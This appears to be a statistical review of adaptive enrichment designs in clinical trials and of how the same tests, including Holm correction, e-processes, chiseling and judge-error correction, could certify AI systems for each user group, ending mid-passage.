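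The breast cancer trial I-SPY 2 tests many drugs at once and assigns patients more often to those that are doing well against their type of tumour. A drug that looks promising enough in one or more tumour types "graduates", meaning it is ready for a larger phase III trial in those patients. Each drug's population therefore narrows, while the trial as a whole continues to recruit patients with several tumour types. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) reports that nine of 23 drug arms graduated. This shows that a trial can sort drugs by tumour type on a large scale. But graduation is only a prediction of success in phase III, so the count doesn't show how often the trial matched a drug to the right patients.

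### Enrichment in the trial of an AI system

IDx-DR is an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to read them. Abràmoff and colleagues published its main trial in 2018 as *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The trial used enriched recruitment, but for a different purpose than TAPPAS did.

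Most people with diabetes who visit a primary care clinic don't have the eye disease, so a trial needs many patients to measure how often the system detects it. To find 200 cases, investigators must recruit 2,000 patients if 10% have the disease, but only 800 if 25% do. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have the disease. They chose these patients to get enough cases, not because the system seemed to work for them.

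Recruitment of this kind can still distort the results, because disease in these patients may be more advanced and easier to see. Abràmoff and colleagues corrected their accuracy figures for this. Suppose a system detects 90% of cases among patients with poor blood sugar control and 80% among the rest. If 150 of the 200 cases in the trial come from the first group, the system detects 87.5% overall. If only 40% of cases in ordinary clinics come from that group, weighting the two detection rates by the ordinary mix gives 84%. An evaluator who required 85% would accept the system on the raw figure and reject it on the corrected one. The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the investigators know the ordinary mix.

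### How much depends on the interim rule

A reanalysis of the heart trial MADIT-CRT shows that two reasonable interim rules can lead to different conclusions from the same data. The trial gave 1,820 patients either a standard implanted defibrillator or one that also coordinates the two sides of the heart. The newer device reduced deaths and heart failure events (hazard ratio 0.62). Regulatory reviewers then examined many subgroups and found that the benefit was concentrated in patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical system. The hazard ratio was 0.43 for these patients, who made up about 70% of the trial, and 1.32 for the others (confidence interval 0.85 to 2.04). The approved use covers only patients with the block.

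Gao, who worked at the FDA, asked what an enrichment trial would have shown. *An Application of Adaptive Enrichment Design to CRT Trial Data* (2012) splits the patients at random into two halves of 910 and uses the first half as stage 1. The z-statistic was 1.86 overall, 2.93 in patients with the block and −0.60 in those without it. Gao then applied Rosenblum and van der Laan's test with two interim rules.

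| Interim rule | Recruitment in stage 2 | Stage 2 z | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone if the overall z exceeds 1.5 | Everyone | 4.11 | The device helps on average in the full population |
| Keep everyone only if both groups' z-statistics have the same sign | Only patients with the block | 6.74 | The device helps patients with the block |

Both conclusions are statistically valid, but they could lead to different approvals. Under the first rule, the claim would also cover patients without the block. In stage 1, 25.6% of those patients had an event with the newer device, compared with 21.6% with the standard one. Under the second rule, 272 such patients would not have entered stage 2. Gao suggests that a manufacturer may prefer the first rule because it can lead to a wider market, while a regulator may prefer the second because it protects patients who may not benefit.

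The exercise is limited because Gao wrote the rules after the trial's results were known and used a single random split. The second rule also required 910 patients with the block when only 638 remained, so Gao drew some of those patients more than once.

Gao also simulated a treatment that helped 70% of patients and slightly harmed the rest. Trials with a stricter condition for keeping everyone were more likely to show a benefit in some population. But this measure counts a benefit in a narrow population the same as one in a broad population, so it doesn't account for excluded people who would have benefited.

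### Subgroup findings often fail to replicate

An enrichment trial is useful only if the difference between the groups is real. *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Wallach et al., 2017) found that most of the published subgroup claims it examined lacked statistical support. Researchers had rarely tried to confirm the supported claims, and the attempts the paper identified did not succeed.

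One reason is that trials are poor at detecting differences between groups. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug's overall effect at the two-sided 5% level. Its chance of detecting a difference of the same size between two equal halves of its patients is only about 29%. Halfway through recruitment, when an enrichment trial might have to choose which patients to keep recruiting, the chance is about 17%.

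Many of the subgroup differences that reach significance will be false. If investigators test 100 possible differences, of which ten are real, and have a 29% chance of detecting each real one, they will find about three of the ten. They will also get four or five false positives from the other 90 tests, so more than half of their significant findings will be due to chance.

An enrichment trial partly answers this objection, because it retests the treatment on new patients from the chosen subgroup. If the early benefit there was due to chance, stage 2 will probably reveal that. But the trial does not retest the decision to exclude everyone else, because once recruitment closes for the complementary subgroup, the trial's only evidence against a benefit there comes from stage 1.

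### The winner's curse

Even when the selected group benefits, the winner's curse can inflate its estimated effect. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.2 SD in each of two groups, and stage 1 enrols 200 patients from each. The standard error of each estimate is 0.14 SD, so one group will look better by luck. On average, the better-looking group has an estimated effect of 0.28 SD, which is 40% too high.

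If the investigators recruit another 200 patients from that group and pool all its data, the average estimate falls to 0.24 SD. With five groups to choose from, the average would be 0.36 SD after stage 1 and 0.28 SD after pooling. The bias is much smaller when the treatment really does work better in one group. If the true effects are 0.4 SD and zero, the selected group's stage 1 estimate is about 0.01 SD too high on average.

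Investigators could remove the bias by reporting only the stage 2 estimate, but that estimate is less precise. In the example with two equal groups, its typical error is 0.14 SD, versus 0.10 SD for the pooled estimate. The pooled estimate is therefore usually closer to the truth, even though it tends to be too high.

A bootstrap correction is meant to remove most of the bias while keeping the precision. Statisticians use the trial's results to simulate many artificial trials and apply the same selection rule in each. They measure how far the selected group's estimate exceeds the effect built into the simulation, then subtract that amount from the real estimate. This requires a selection rule that they can write down and repeat. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement*, also note that such corrections fix the estimate but don't change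 the recruitment decision. If chance led investigators to recruit the wrong group, the patients they excluded remain excluded even after the estimate is corrected.

### Changing recruitment gradually

Shao and colleagues propose to change the mix of patients by degrees instead of picking a winner. After stage 1, the investigators choose the share p of subgroup 1 in the whole trial that gives the highest value of this objective function:

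[p·τ₁ + (1 − p)·τ₂] / √[p·V₁ + (1 − p)·V₂] − λ·[p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term measures how easy a benefit is to detect. Its numerator is the average treatment effect in the recruited mix, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the effects in the two subgroups. Recruiting more of the group with the larger effect raises this average. The denominator measures the noise in the average. V₁ and V₂ are larger for groups whose outcomes vary more, so the rule is less likely to favour a group with a large but uncertain effect.

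The second term penalizes moving away from the original population, in which subgroup 1 had share q. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q and grows slowly at first, then faster, as p moves away from q. The investigators fix λ in advance to set the weight of the penalty. If λ is zero, only the chance of detecting a benefit matters, while a very large λ keeps the mix close to the original.

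In the invented trial from the previous section, the stage 1 estimates were 0.28 SD in S and −0.04 SD in the complementary subgroup, and each subgroup made up half of the patients. With equal randomisation and outcomes measured in standard deviations, V₁ and V₂ are both 4. If stage 2 is as large as stage 1 and λ is 0.5, three possible mixes compare as follows.

| Share of S in stage 2 | Share of S in whole trial | First term | Penalty | Total |
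|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.0600 | 0 | 0.0600 |
| 66% | 58% | 0.0727 | 0.0063 | 0.0664 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.1000 | 0.0654 | 0.0346 |

The middle row shows the best possible mix at this λ. The investigators would take about two-thirds of their new patients from S and continue to collect data on patients outside S. A λ of 0.21 would raise the share of stage 2 patients who come from S to 86%, and a λ of 1 would lower it to 58%.

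Shao and colleagues simulated trials of 1,000 patients, using a one-sided test with a 5% limit on false positives. When the drug had no effect, a pick-the-winner rule with an uncorrected test gave false positives in 7.1% of trials. The new design gave them in 3.9% to 5.3%, depending on λ.

When the true effects were 0.10 and 0.15 SD, the new design detected a benefit in 64.0% of trials with λ at 0.5 and in 60.0% with no penalty. The penalty helped because the early data were too noisy to identify the better group reliably. But a trial that never changed its recruitment detected a benefit 62.3% of the time, and simulation error alone could explain the gap between that and 64.0%. When the effects were zero and 0.40 SD, setting λ to 0.5 lowered the detection rate slightly, from 99.0% to 98.0%. The trial with unchanged recruitment had a rate of 92.7%.

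No single λ was best in both cases, and investigators have to choose it before they know how much the groups differ. The design also changes what the trial estimates, which becomes the average effect in the mix of patients that the rule selected, for example 58% from S. A regulator deciding whether people outside S should take the drug would still need a separate test for them.

### False claims of benefit for everyone

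The results favour narrowing most strongly when a drug works very well in one group and not at all in another. *BOP2-ENR* (Takeda, Yimer and Kojima, 2026) presents a design for early cancer trials that have no control group and instead compare the response rate with a historical one. A trial using this design recruits patients with and without a biological marker, and can stop recruiting those without it.

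In one of their scenarios, the historical response rate is 20%, and the investigators plan to enroll 40 patients without the marker and 20 with it. To claim that the drug works for everyone, the investigators need at least 18 responses among the 60. Suppose the drug does nothing for patients without the marker, but half of those with it respond. On average, eight patients in the first group and ten in the second will respond, for a total of 18. Without interim looks, the investigators could therefore easily claim a benefit for everyone when two-thirds of the patients gain nothing.

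BOP2-ENR guards against this with three interim looks. At the first look, the investigators stop recruiting patients without the marker if no more than two of the first ten have responded. If the true response rate in this group is 20%, this happens 68% of the time. A group that gains nothing passes all three looks only 4.5% of the time. A claim that the drug works for everyone requires the group without the marker to pass all three, so the probability of making that claim falsely can't exceed 4.5%, however well the drug works in patients with the marker.

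Takeda and colleagues simulated eight scenarios in which the outcome was whether a patient responded. The rate of false claims that the treatment works for everyone was at most 4.7%. When they switched enrichment off and left the other settings alone, the rate rose to almost 100% in the case where nearly every patient with the marker responds. Under more ordinary assumptions, an older version of the design that ignores the marker declared overall success in 49% to 71% of trials in which only patients with the marker benefited. A stricter final test does not reliably prevent this, because a strong enough result in one group can push the combined total past the threshold.

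This protection makes the trial more likely to miss the broad claim when the drug works for everyone. In the scenario above, a useful drug would raise the response rate to 40% in patients without the marker. That group would get through all three looks only 72% of the time, so the trial would miss the correct broad claim at least 28% of the time. Across the eight scenarios, the chance of making that claim was between 43% and 69%. Takeda and colleagues recommend recruiting more patients without the marker if the broad claim is the main goal.

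The error guarantee also assumes that a drug that works in patients without the marker will work in patients with it. In simulations where this assumption was false and the two groups had different historical response rates, 7% to 16% of trials falsely showed a benefit for patients with the marker. Takeda and colleagues therefore recommend that investigators check the assumption against outside evidence before adopting the design.

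## How would the same test be run on an AI system's user groups?

A drug trial has to reject the hypothesis of no benefit, and evaluators can put the same burden of proof on an AI system. For each user group, the null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and the evaluators certify the system for that group only if the results reject it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up language model certification this way.

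The starting assumption matters most when there are few test cases. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 2% and a system fails 2 of 30 cases, a rate of 6.7%. Evaluators who started by assuming the system is safe would find no significant evidence against it, because a system that fails exactly 2% of the time would fail at least two of 30 cases in about 12% of studies. They would certify the system because they had tested so few cases. Evaluators who started by assuming it is unsafe would not certify it on the same results.

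### The test for one group

Suppose the evaluators run n independent test cases and count x failures. The exact binomial p-value is the probability that a system failing at exactly the tolerance, τ, would produce x failures or fewer:

p = Σ C(n, i) · τⁱ · (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The sum runs from i = 0 to i = x, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The formula uses τ because, of all the failure rates that count as unsafe, τ is the most likely to produce a low count. If there are no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − τ)ⁿ. It does not rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when failures are this rare.

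### An example with four clinics

In an invented example, a hospital group tests a chatbot that answers questions about medication. The group runs 400 test cases at each of four clinics, with a tolerance of 2% and a familywise error rate of 5%. The chatbot fails 1 case at clinic A, 3 at clinic B, 9 at clinic C and 2 at clinic D.

The evaluators use the Holm procedure to correct for testing four groups. They rank the p-values from lowest to highest. They compare the lowest with 5% divided by four, the next with 5% divided by three, and so on, and stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

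| Clinic | Failures in 400 cases | Observed rate | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25% | 0.003 | 0.0125 | Certified |
| D | 2 | 0.50% | 0.013 | 0.0167 | Certified |
| B | 3 | 0.75% | 0.041 | 0.025 | Not certified |
| C | 9 | 2.25% | 0.72 | Not reached | Not certified |

The Holm procedure is a quick form of closed testing. Suppose two of the four clinics are unsafe. When the evaluators reach the first of them, at least two clinics are still in the list, so the threshold is 0.025 or lower. The chance that either unsafe clinic has a p-value that low is at most 5%, even if the results at the clinics are related. The procedure is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which would hold every clinic to a threshold of 0.0125. Clinic D, with a p-value of 0.0131, would fail under that correction.

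Clinic B's observed failure rate is well below the tolerance, but three failures in 400 cases are not strong enough evidence to certify it when the evaluators are testing four clinics at once. B would have passed if it had been the only clinic tested, and missing certification doesn't mean that the chatbot is unsafe there. Good systems will often miss certification in this way. If the true failure rate at a clinic is 0.5%, 400 cases are enough to certify it 86% of the time when it is the only clinic, but only 41% of the time when it has to meet the 0.0125 threshold.

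If the evaluators had pooled the clinics, they would have counted 15 failures in 1,600 cases, with a p-value of about 0.0006. They would then have certified the system for everyone, including patients at clinic C, where the observed failure rate was 2.25%. As in the gefitinib trial, the pooled result is correct only for the average. The winner's curse applies here too, so the true failure rates at A and D are probably somewhat higher than the observed 0.25% and 0.50%.

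*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed sequence testing, which can certify more groups from the same data. The evaluators choose an order for the groups before they see any results, then test each group in turn at the full 5% level and stop at the first one that fails. With the order A, D, B, C, they would certify three clinics, including B. If they had put C first, they would have certified none. The method therefore works best when the evaluators have good reason to predict where the system is strongest.

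### The cost of more groups

The next table shows how many test cases each group needs at a 2% tolerance and a 5% familywise error rate if the system never fails.

| Groups | Cases per group | Cases in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 149 |
| 4 | 217 | 868 |
| 20 | 297 | 5,940 |
| 1,000 | 491 | 491,000 |

Testing a thousand groups takes more than 3,000 times as many cases as testing one, mainly because every group needs its own cases. Without a correction for multiple testing, a thousand groups would need 149,000 cases, and the correction roughly triples that number.

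Lowering the tolerance from 2% to 0.1% also raises the number of cases a single group needs without a failure from 149 to 2,995. All these figures are minimums, because a single failure in the smallest permitted sample prevents certification. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 149 cases without a failure only 47% of the time.

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, finds a similar drawback when evaluators compare two systems and monitor the results continuously. In a simplified example with J equally common groups, evaluators who maintain a separate guarantee for each group need on the order of J times as many cases to reach a conclusion about the average as evaluators who pool the data. Hait therefore recommends pooling when only the average matters, and separate guarantees when evaluators have to report results for each group.

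Groups can also overlap. One patient may be over 75, a Spanish speaker and a user of clinic B, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The Holm procedure remains valid for overlapping groups, but it can be stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data, to calculate bounds on a model's performance in all the groups at once. Auditors can then flag the groups where the model does badly and certify those where it does well enough. The method can handle infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range.

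### When another AI model counts the failures

Experts can't realistically mark 491,000 answers, so evaluators often have a second language model judge them. The judge makes mistakes, however, which changes the meaning of the failure count. Feng and colleagues correct for this by converting the tolerance into the rate at which the judge would flag answers from a system that fails exactly at the tolerance:

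τ′ = F + (T − F) · τ

T is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and F is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a lenient judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of good answers. A system with a true failure rate of 2% would then appear to fail about 1.4% of the time. Evaluators who compared this apparent rate with the original 2% could certify a system whose true failure rate was almost 3%. But if a strict judge wrongly flags 3% of good answers, even a perfect system would appear to fail 3% of the time and would almost never pass a large test.

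Evaluators estimate T and F from a smaller set of answers marked by both people and the judge. Feng and colleagues make the test stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In an illustration with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, every practical method they tried was clearly less likely to certify a good model than a test given the judge's exact error rates. If the judge is poor enough, evaluators do better using the human labels alone.

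A judge may also be more accurate for some groups than for others. If it catches 90% of dangerous answers in English but only 60% in Hausa, using a single correction for both would underestimate how often Hausa speakers get dangerous answers. The evaluators would need enough human labels from each group to include some real failures.

### Repeated checkpoints

Clinic B came close to certification. If the evaluators ran another 36 cases there and found no failures, it would have three failures in 436 cases and a p-value just under 0.025. But applying the same threshold again whenever a clinic narrowly misses would give it more than one chance to pass by luck.

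The effect is largest when evaluators check after every case. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 2%, so the group should not pass. A single test at the 5% level after 400 cases would wrongly certify it about 4% of the time. If the evaluators instead calculate the p-value after each case and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they will wrongly certify the group by case 400 in about 11% of studies, and the error rate keeps rising if they continue. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

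Error spending is the usual solution in clinical trials. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares a 5% error rate to $5 in a bank account. Investigators who plan three interim analyses might spend $1 on each and keep $2 for the final analysis.

*Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* summarises several standard spending plans. Pocock's plan uses the same significance level at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first, which suits the instability of early results, and leaves the last test close to the full level. Both plans originally required investigators to fix the number of looks and space them equally. Lan and DeMets later removed this requirement by introducing spending functions, which link the error spent so far to the amount of data collected.

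An AI evaluation would have to divide its permitted error among checkpoints as well as groups. With four clinics and four checkpoints, an equal split allows about 0.3% for each test. A clinic would then need 286 cases without a failure to pass at any checkpoint, compared with 217 if there were only one checkpoint.

Evaluators who can't plan their checkpoints can use a test that remains valid whenever they stop. One such test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the failure rate is 2% or higher. The evaluators start with a stake of 1 for each clinic. To bet that the failure rate is nearer 0.5% than 2%, they multiply the stake by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, after each success and by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, after each failure. On average, the stake stays the same if the true rate is 2% and shrinks if the rate is higher. A large stake is therefore evidence that the failure rate is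 below 2%.

Such a running stake is an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the evaluators look and for whatever reason they stop. If four clinics share a 5% error rate equally, α is 1.25% for each clinic, so each stake has to reach 80. *CELEUS* (2026) applies this rule to evaluations of language models in which the evaluators choose the most informative answers to check.

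After 400 cases, the stake would be about 107 for clinic A, 26 for D and 6.5 for B. The evaluators could certify only A at that point, whereas the Holm procedure certified A and D. However, they could keep testing the others, and D would pass after another 74 cases without a failure. A clinic with no failures would pass after 289 cases, almost the same number as with four planned checkpoints.

Evaluators may also use a checkpoint to stop testing at a clinic where the system is doing badly, such as C. Stopping needs less evidence than certifying, because it can't cause a false certification. *Adaptive Identification of Populations with Treatment Benefit in Clinical Trials* makes the same distinction for drug trials. One of its two algorithms accepts a subgroup only after a strict test that corrects for the number of subgroups, but uses a looser rule to drop one once a worthwhile benefit looks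 unlikely.

The other algorithm repeatedly removes the weakest subgroup until the treatment works on average in those that remain. For the clinics, the evaluators would remove C and test A, B and D together, with six failures in 1,200 cases. This would probably cover B sooner than testing it separately. But the evaluators could then claim only that the average failure rate across the three is below 2%, and B's own rate could be higher.

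### Groups that nobody named beforehand

Prespecification limits the test to groups the evaluators thought of in advance. The evaluators in the example knew they wanted to compare four clinics, but a chatbot might fail on long conversations about drug interactions, a group nobody thought to list.

The simplest way to avoid this is to split the data, search one half for a group in which the system does well, and then test that group on the other half. This is valid, but it wastes information, because cases in the second half that fall outside the chosen group are not used in either step. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) presents a method that uses them.

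Chiseling starts with everyone and cuts parts away. Suppose a company has 3,000 test conversations and has recorded the language, length and topic of each. The results are known to a computer but hidden from the evaluators, who proceed as follows:

1. They reveal the results of 500 conversations chosen at random and use them to train a model that predicts failure from the recorded traits. The region under consideration still includes every kind of conversation, and the other 2,500 results stay hidden.
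2. They shrink the region slightly by cutting away the kind of conversation with the highest predicted failure rate. As soon as a hidden conversation falls outside the region, they may see its result.
3. They retrain the model with that result and shrink the region again. The new results may change where they cut. They might begin with long conversations, for example, and then find that drug interactions are the bigger problem.
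4. When the model predicts that everything left is acceptably safe, they test the region on the results that are still hidden. If 1,000 conversations remain and the tolerance is 2%, they can certify the region at the 5% level with up to 12 failures.
5. If the region doesn't pass, they may shrink it further and test again, provided they did not spend the whole 5% on the first test.

The evaluators must decide where to cut using only the results outside the current region. The results inside it are hidden and can't have influenced its shape, so they are still a random sample of that kind of conversation. Cheng and colleagues call such a region "untarnished". If the evaluators had looked at the results inside and cut around the failures, the remaining conversations would look safe however bad the system was.

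The tests in steps 4 and 5 share an error budget. If the evaluators spend α₁ on the first test, α₂ on the second and so on, the levels have to satisfy this condition:

1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)… ≤ 5%

If they use 2.5% on the first region, for instance, about 2.6% remains for a second. The second region lies inside the first, so the two tests share most of their data. Chiseling accounts for this by calculating each new threshold given that the earlier tests failed. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, the calculation is exact for any sample size. Conditioning on the earlier failures can also make the next threshold easier to meet, because an unsafe region is less likely to produce a good result once a larger region containing it has failed.

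The evaluators can use any machine-learning model to choose the cuts. A poor model will probably produce a region that fails its test or is smaller than necessary, but it doesn't raise the Type I error rate. The method therefore suits groups that nobody named beforehand. The evaluators must record the relevant traits, but they don't need to know which combinations matter.

Cheng and colleagues compared chiseling with data-splitting methods, scoring each method by the size of the region it found and how far the region's average exceeded the required level. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and a required success rate of 90%, chiseling's best score was 40% to 150% higher than the next-best method's. These simulations are the closest to an AI safety test, although the 10% failure rate they allow is high.

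Cheng and colleagues also tried chiseling on a well-known experiment from the General Social Survey, in which interviewers described the same government spending as either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". The second wording raises support by about 35 percentage points overall. They searched 36,501 responses for a group of people for whom the effect was above 45 points. Chiseling found a group of about 4% of respondents, with an observed effect of 50 points.

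When chiseling is used for certification, the evaluators can't restore anything they have cut away, even if later results show that the cut was a mistake. The remaining region may also be too complicated to turn into an access rule. Cheng and colleagues offer a version that produces simple ranges, such as "conversations under 20 messages with users aged 18 to 65", and they used it for the survey.

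The guarantee also applies only to the region's average. Suppose 1,000 conversations remain, and the system fails in six of the 50 from one group (12%) and in four of the other 950. The region passes with ten failures. Chiseling can therefore hide a small group with a high failure rate, as the pooled test did on a larger scale, if its model doesn't detect that group.

In *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, Li and Imai (2026) offer an alternative for evaluators who already have a score that ranks people by expected benefit. They calculate a lower limit for the average treatment effect among the top 10%, the top 20% and every other share at once. Evaluators can choose whichever cut-off they like after seeing all the results, and the limit still holds, even if the score ranks people poorly. But the method relies on large samples, and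 because it was built for randomised experiments, it is most useful where evaluators compare the AI system with an alternative.

Zhou and colleagues search for an unnamed group in which the system fails. Their auditor uses earlier results to pick each new test case, and bets that the system performs below standard in the group the case comes from. The test starts by assuming that the system performs adequately in every group above a minimum size, such as 5% of all cases, whereas certification starts from the opposite assumption. A large enough stake shows that the system fails in at least one such group.

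The method was tested on a language model that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor was given only a numerical representation of each query, not its category, yet it learned to concentrate on the categories where the model was weakest.

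An audit that finds no bad group is much harder to interpret than one that does. Zhou and colleagues add a second test that declares the audit passed, but a pass means only that this auditor's search did not keep leading to failing groups. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed a system that had a real weakness, because the plan was unlikely to expose it. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the system is sound in every sizeable group only if the auditor would eventually find a bad group whenever one exists, and only as the number of test cases grows without limit. This kind of audit therefore provides stronger grounds for refusing certification than for granting it.

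### Choosing which answers to release

Evaluators can also restrict which of a system's answers are released, regardless of who the user is. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies the certification test to this choice. One AI model, the generator, answers a question, and another, the verifier, scores the answer and gives feedback. The generator can revise its answer for up to ten rounds. If an answer scores high enough, the system releases it without human review. Otherwise, a human expert does the task.

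The organisation must choose a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. Cho and Sun considered three scores (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and up to ten rounds, which gives 30 possible release rules. Before deployment, the organisation runs the workflow on pilot tasks and randomly assigns one of the three scores to each task. Experts check the first answer that reaches the assigned score. One check can count towards several rules, because an answer released in round three would also be released under any limit of three rounds or more.

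For each rule, the null hypothesis is that at least 5% of the released answers are wrong. Cho and Sun calculate an exact binomial p-value for each rule and apply a weighted Holm procedure. The weights give a larger share of the permitted error to rules that allow all ten rounds. Cho and Sun then choose the rule that releases the most answers among those that pass. If no rule passes, the experts continue to do everything. The probability of choosing a rule that exceeds the 5% limit is at most 10%.

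The experiment used questions about company financial reports, with 7,495 for the pilots and 1,000 held back to measure the results. The pilot was repeated 30 times for each number of expert checks.

| Expert checks | Average share of tasks automated | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.50% | 1.20% |
| 2,000 | 11.45% | 1.19% |
| 3,000 | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| 5,000 | 24.17% | 1.20% |

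The rise from 2.50% to 24.17% came mainly from a higher chance of having enough evidence to use one rule, rather than from the AI gradually taking on more work. That rule requires a perfect score within ten rounds and automates 25% of tasks whenever it passes. With 1,000 checks, it passed in three of the 30 pilots, and no rule passed in the other 27. With 5,000 checks, it passed in 29 of the 30.

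That rule needed so many checks partly because few answers receive a perfect score. At the rates seen in the held-back questions, no more than about 130 of every 1,000 checks would have tested the rule. To be sure of approval, it would have needed 88 checked answers with no errors, or 128 with one error.

The rule released answers to 250 of the 1,000 held-back questions, and three of those answers were wrong. That error rate of 1.20% is far below the 5% limit, but it is based on a small number of answers. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 3.5%, which is still within the limit. Repeating the pilot 30 times did not make the figure more precise, because every pilot used the same held-back questions.

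Cho and Sun also tried rules that relied on the verifier alone, but its confidence could not replace evidence from experts. The rules released an answer after three or five consecutive high scores. With a minimum score of 0.90 or 0.95, they automated 77% to 87% of tasks, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong. With a minimum of 1.00, they automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

On a harder set of questions, the method had the same difficulty as clinic B. The perfect-score rule had an error rate of only 1.48% among the pilot questions, yet it did not pass in any of the 30 pilots at the 5% limit, even with 800 checks. When Cho and Sun raised the limit to 10%, it passed in 22. The number of checks needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit. In one of their simulations, 600 checks were enough to reach the target level of automation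 reliably when the gap was 5 percentage points, but a gap of 1 point required 16,300.

The guarantee applies to released answers on average, so an organisation that wanted it for each user group would need enough expert checks in every group. It also depends on the generator, the verifier and the way they run staying the same after the pilot, and on later tasks coming from the same distribution as the pilot tasks. If the mix of users or questions changes, for example because the company starts to handle reports in another language, the 5% limit may no longer hold.

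## When do interim results justify restricting a system to some users?

A system can miss certification for a group because it fails too often or because the evaluators have tested too few cases. Only a high failure rate is evidence for excluding the group.

### Three findings about a group

To tell these two situations apart, evaluators need a second test that reverses the certification test's starting assumption and assumes the failure rate is at or below the tolerance. If evaluators can reject that assumption, they have shown that the system is unacceptable for the group. The findings below are for one group and 400 test cases, with a tolerance of 2% and both tests at the 5% level.

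| Failures in 400 cases | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Shown acceptable | Certify |
| 4 to 13 | Not yet known | Keep testing under supervision |
| 14 or more | Shown unacceptable | Exclude |

By this standard, clinic C in the four-clinic example belongs in the middle row. Its nine failures put the observed rate above the tolerance, but a system that fails exactly 2% of the time would produce nine or more failures in about 41% of such studies.

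Systems with very different failure rates can fall in the middle row. One with a true failure rate of 1%, half the tolerance, would fall there 57% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would do so 68% of the time. With about 1,000 cases, the evaluators would have roughly an 80% chance of certifying the system with the 1% rate. If the true rate is very close to the tolerance, even a very large test may not show whether it is above or below, so the evaluators should decide beforehand when to stop testing and what happens if the result is still unclear.

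Supervision here means a qualified person checks each answer before anyone acts on it. The group keeps most of the benefit, and the evaluators keep getting data. Evaluators can sometimes stop testing a group on weaker evidence than the last row requires, but barring people from the system may deny them a tool that works well for them.

### The cost of each error

Drug trials narrow their population partly to gain statistical power, as the invented trial did by recruiting only from S. A safety evaluation that tests each group separately gains little power by dropping a group. Excluding one group of users also doesn't make the system safer for the others, so the reason for excluding a group has to be the harm its members might suffer.

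The errors also affect different people in trials and AI evaluations. If a trial wrongly keeps enrollment broad, patients who gain nothing dilute the result, and the trial may miss a real benefit for everyone else. In an AI evaluation that tests each group separately, wrongly admitting a group and wrongly excluding it both mainly hurt that group's members.

Let H be the harm from admitting a group for which the system is unsafe, B the benefit lost by excluding a group for which it is safe, and q the probability that it is unsafe. Admitting the group has an expected cost of qH, and excluding it has an expected cost of (1 − q)B. Exclusion is the cheaper of the two when:

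q > B / (B + H)

If the harm is nine times the lost benefit, the evaluators should exclude the group once q exceeds 10%. If the harm and the lost benefit are equal, the cut-off is 50%. The evaluators can't use a p-value as q, because a p-value is calculated by assuming a particular failure rate. They also need a prior to estimate q, as in the Bayesian trial designs.

Supervised use is a third option. If human checking prevents the harm, preserves the benefit and adds a loss of 0.3B, with H still at nine times B, then unsupervised use has the lowest expected loss when q is below about 3%, exclusion does when q is above 70%, and supervision does in between. If checking adds a loss of more than 0.9B, however, supervision is never the best choice. This may be true for a public chatbot, whose operator can't have a person read every conversation and so faces the harder choice between admitting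 a group and excluding it.

### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction is strongest in intensive care, because errors can be fatal and one hospital's results may poorly predict the next hospital's. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, audited two models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. One was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the other was logistic regression, a simpler weighted formula. Both were trained on 39,046 admissions from one database. The test data also included admissions from a second database, which covers 208 hospitals.

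The audit gives each group of patients a vulnerability score, V(S), which combines the disagreement between the models with the group's death rate. It does not count wrong predictions or harmed patients. Adu Bonsu measures disagreement by the gap in AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The score is:

V(S) = 0.25·D + 0.25·M + 0.5·D·M

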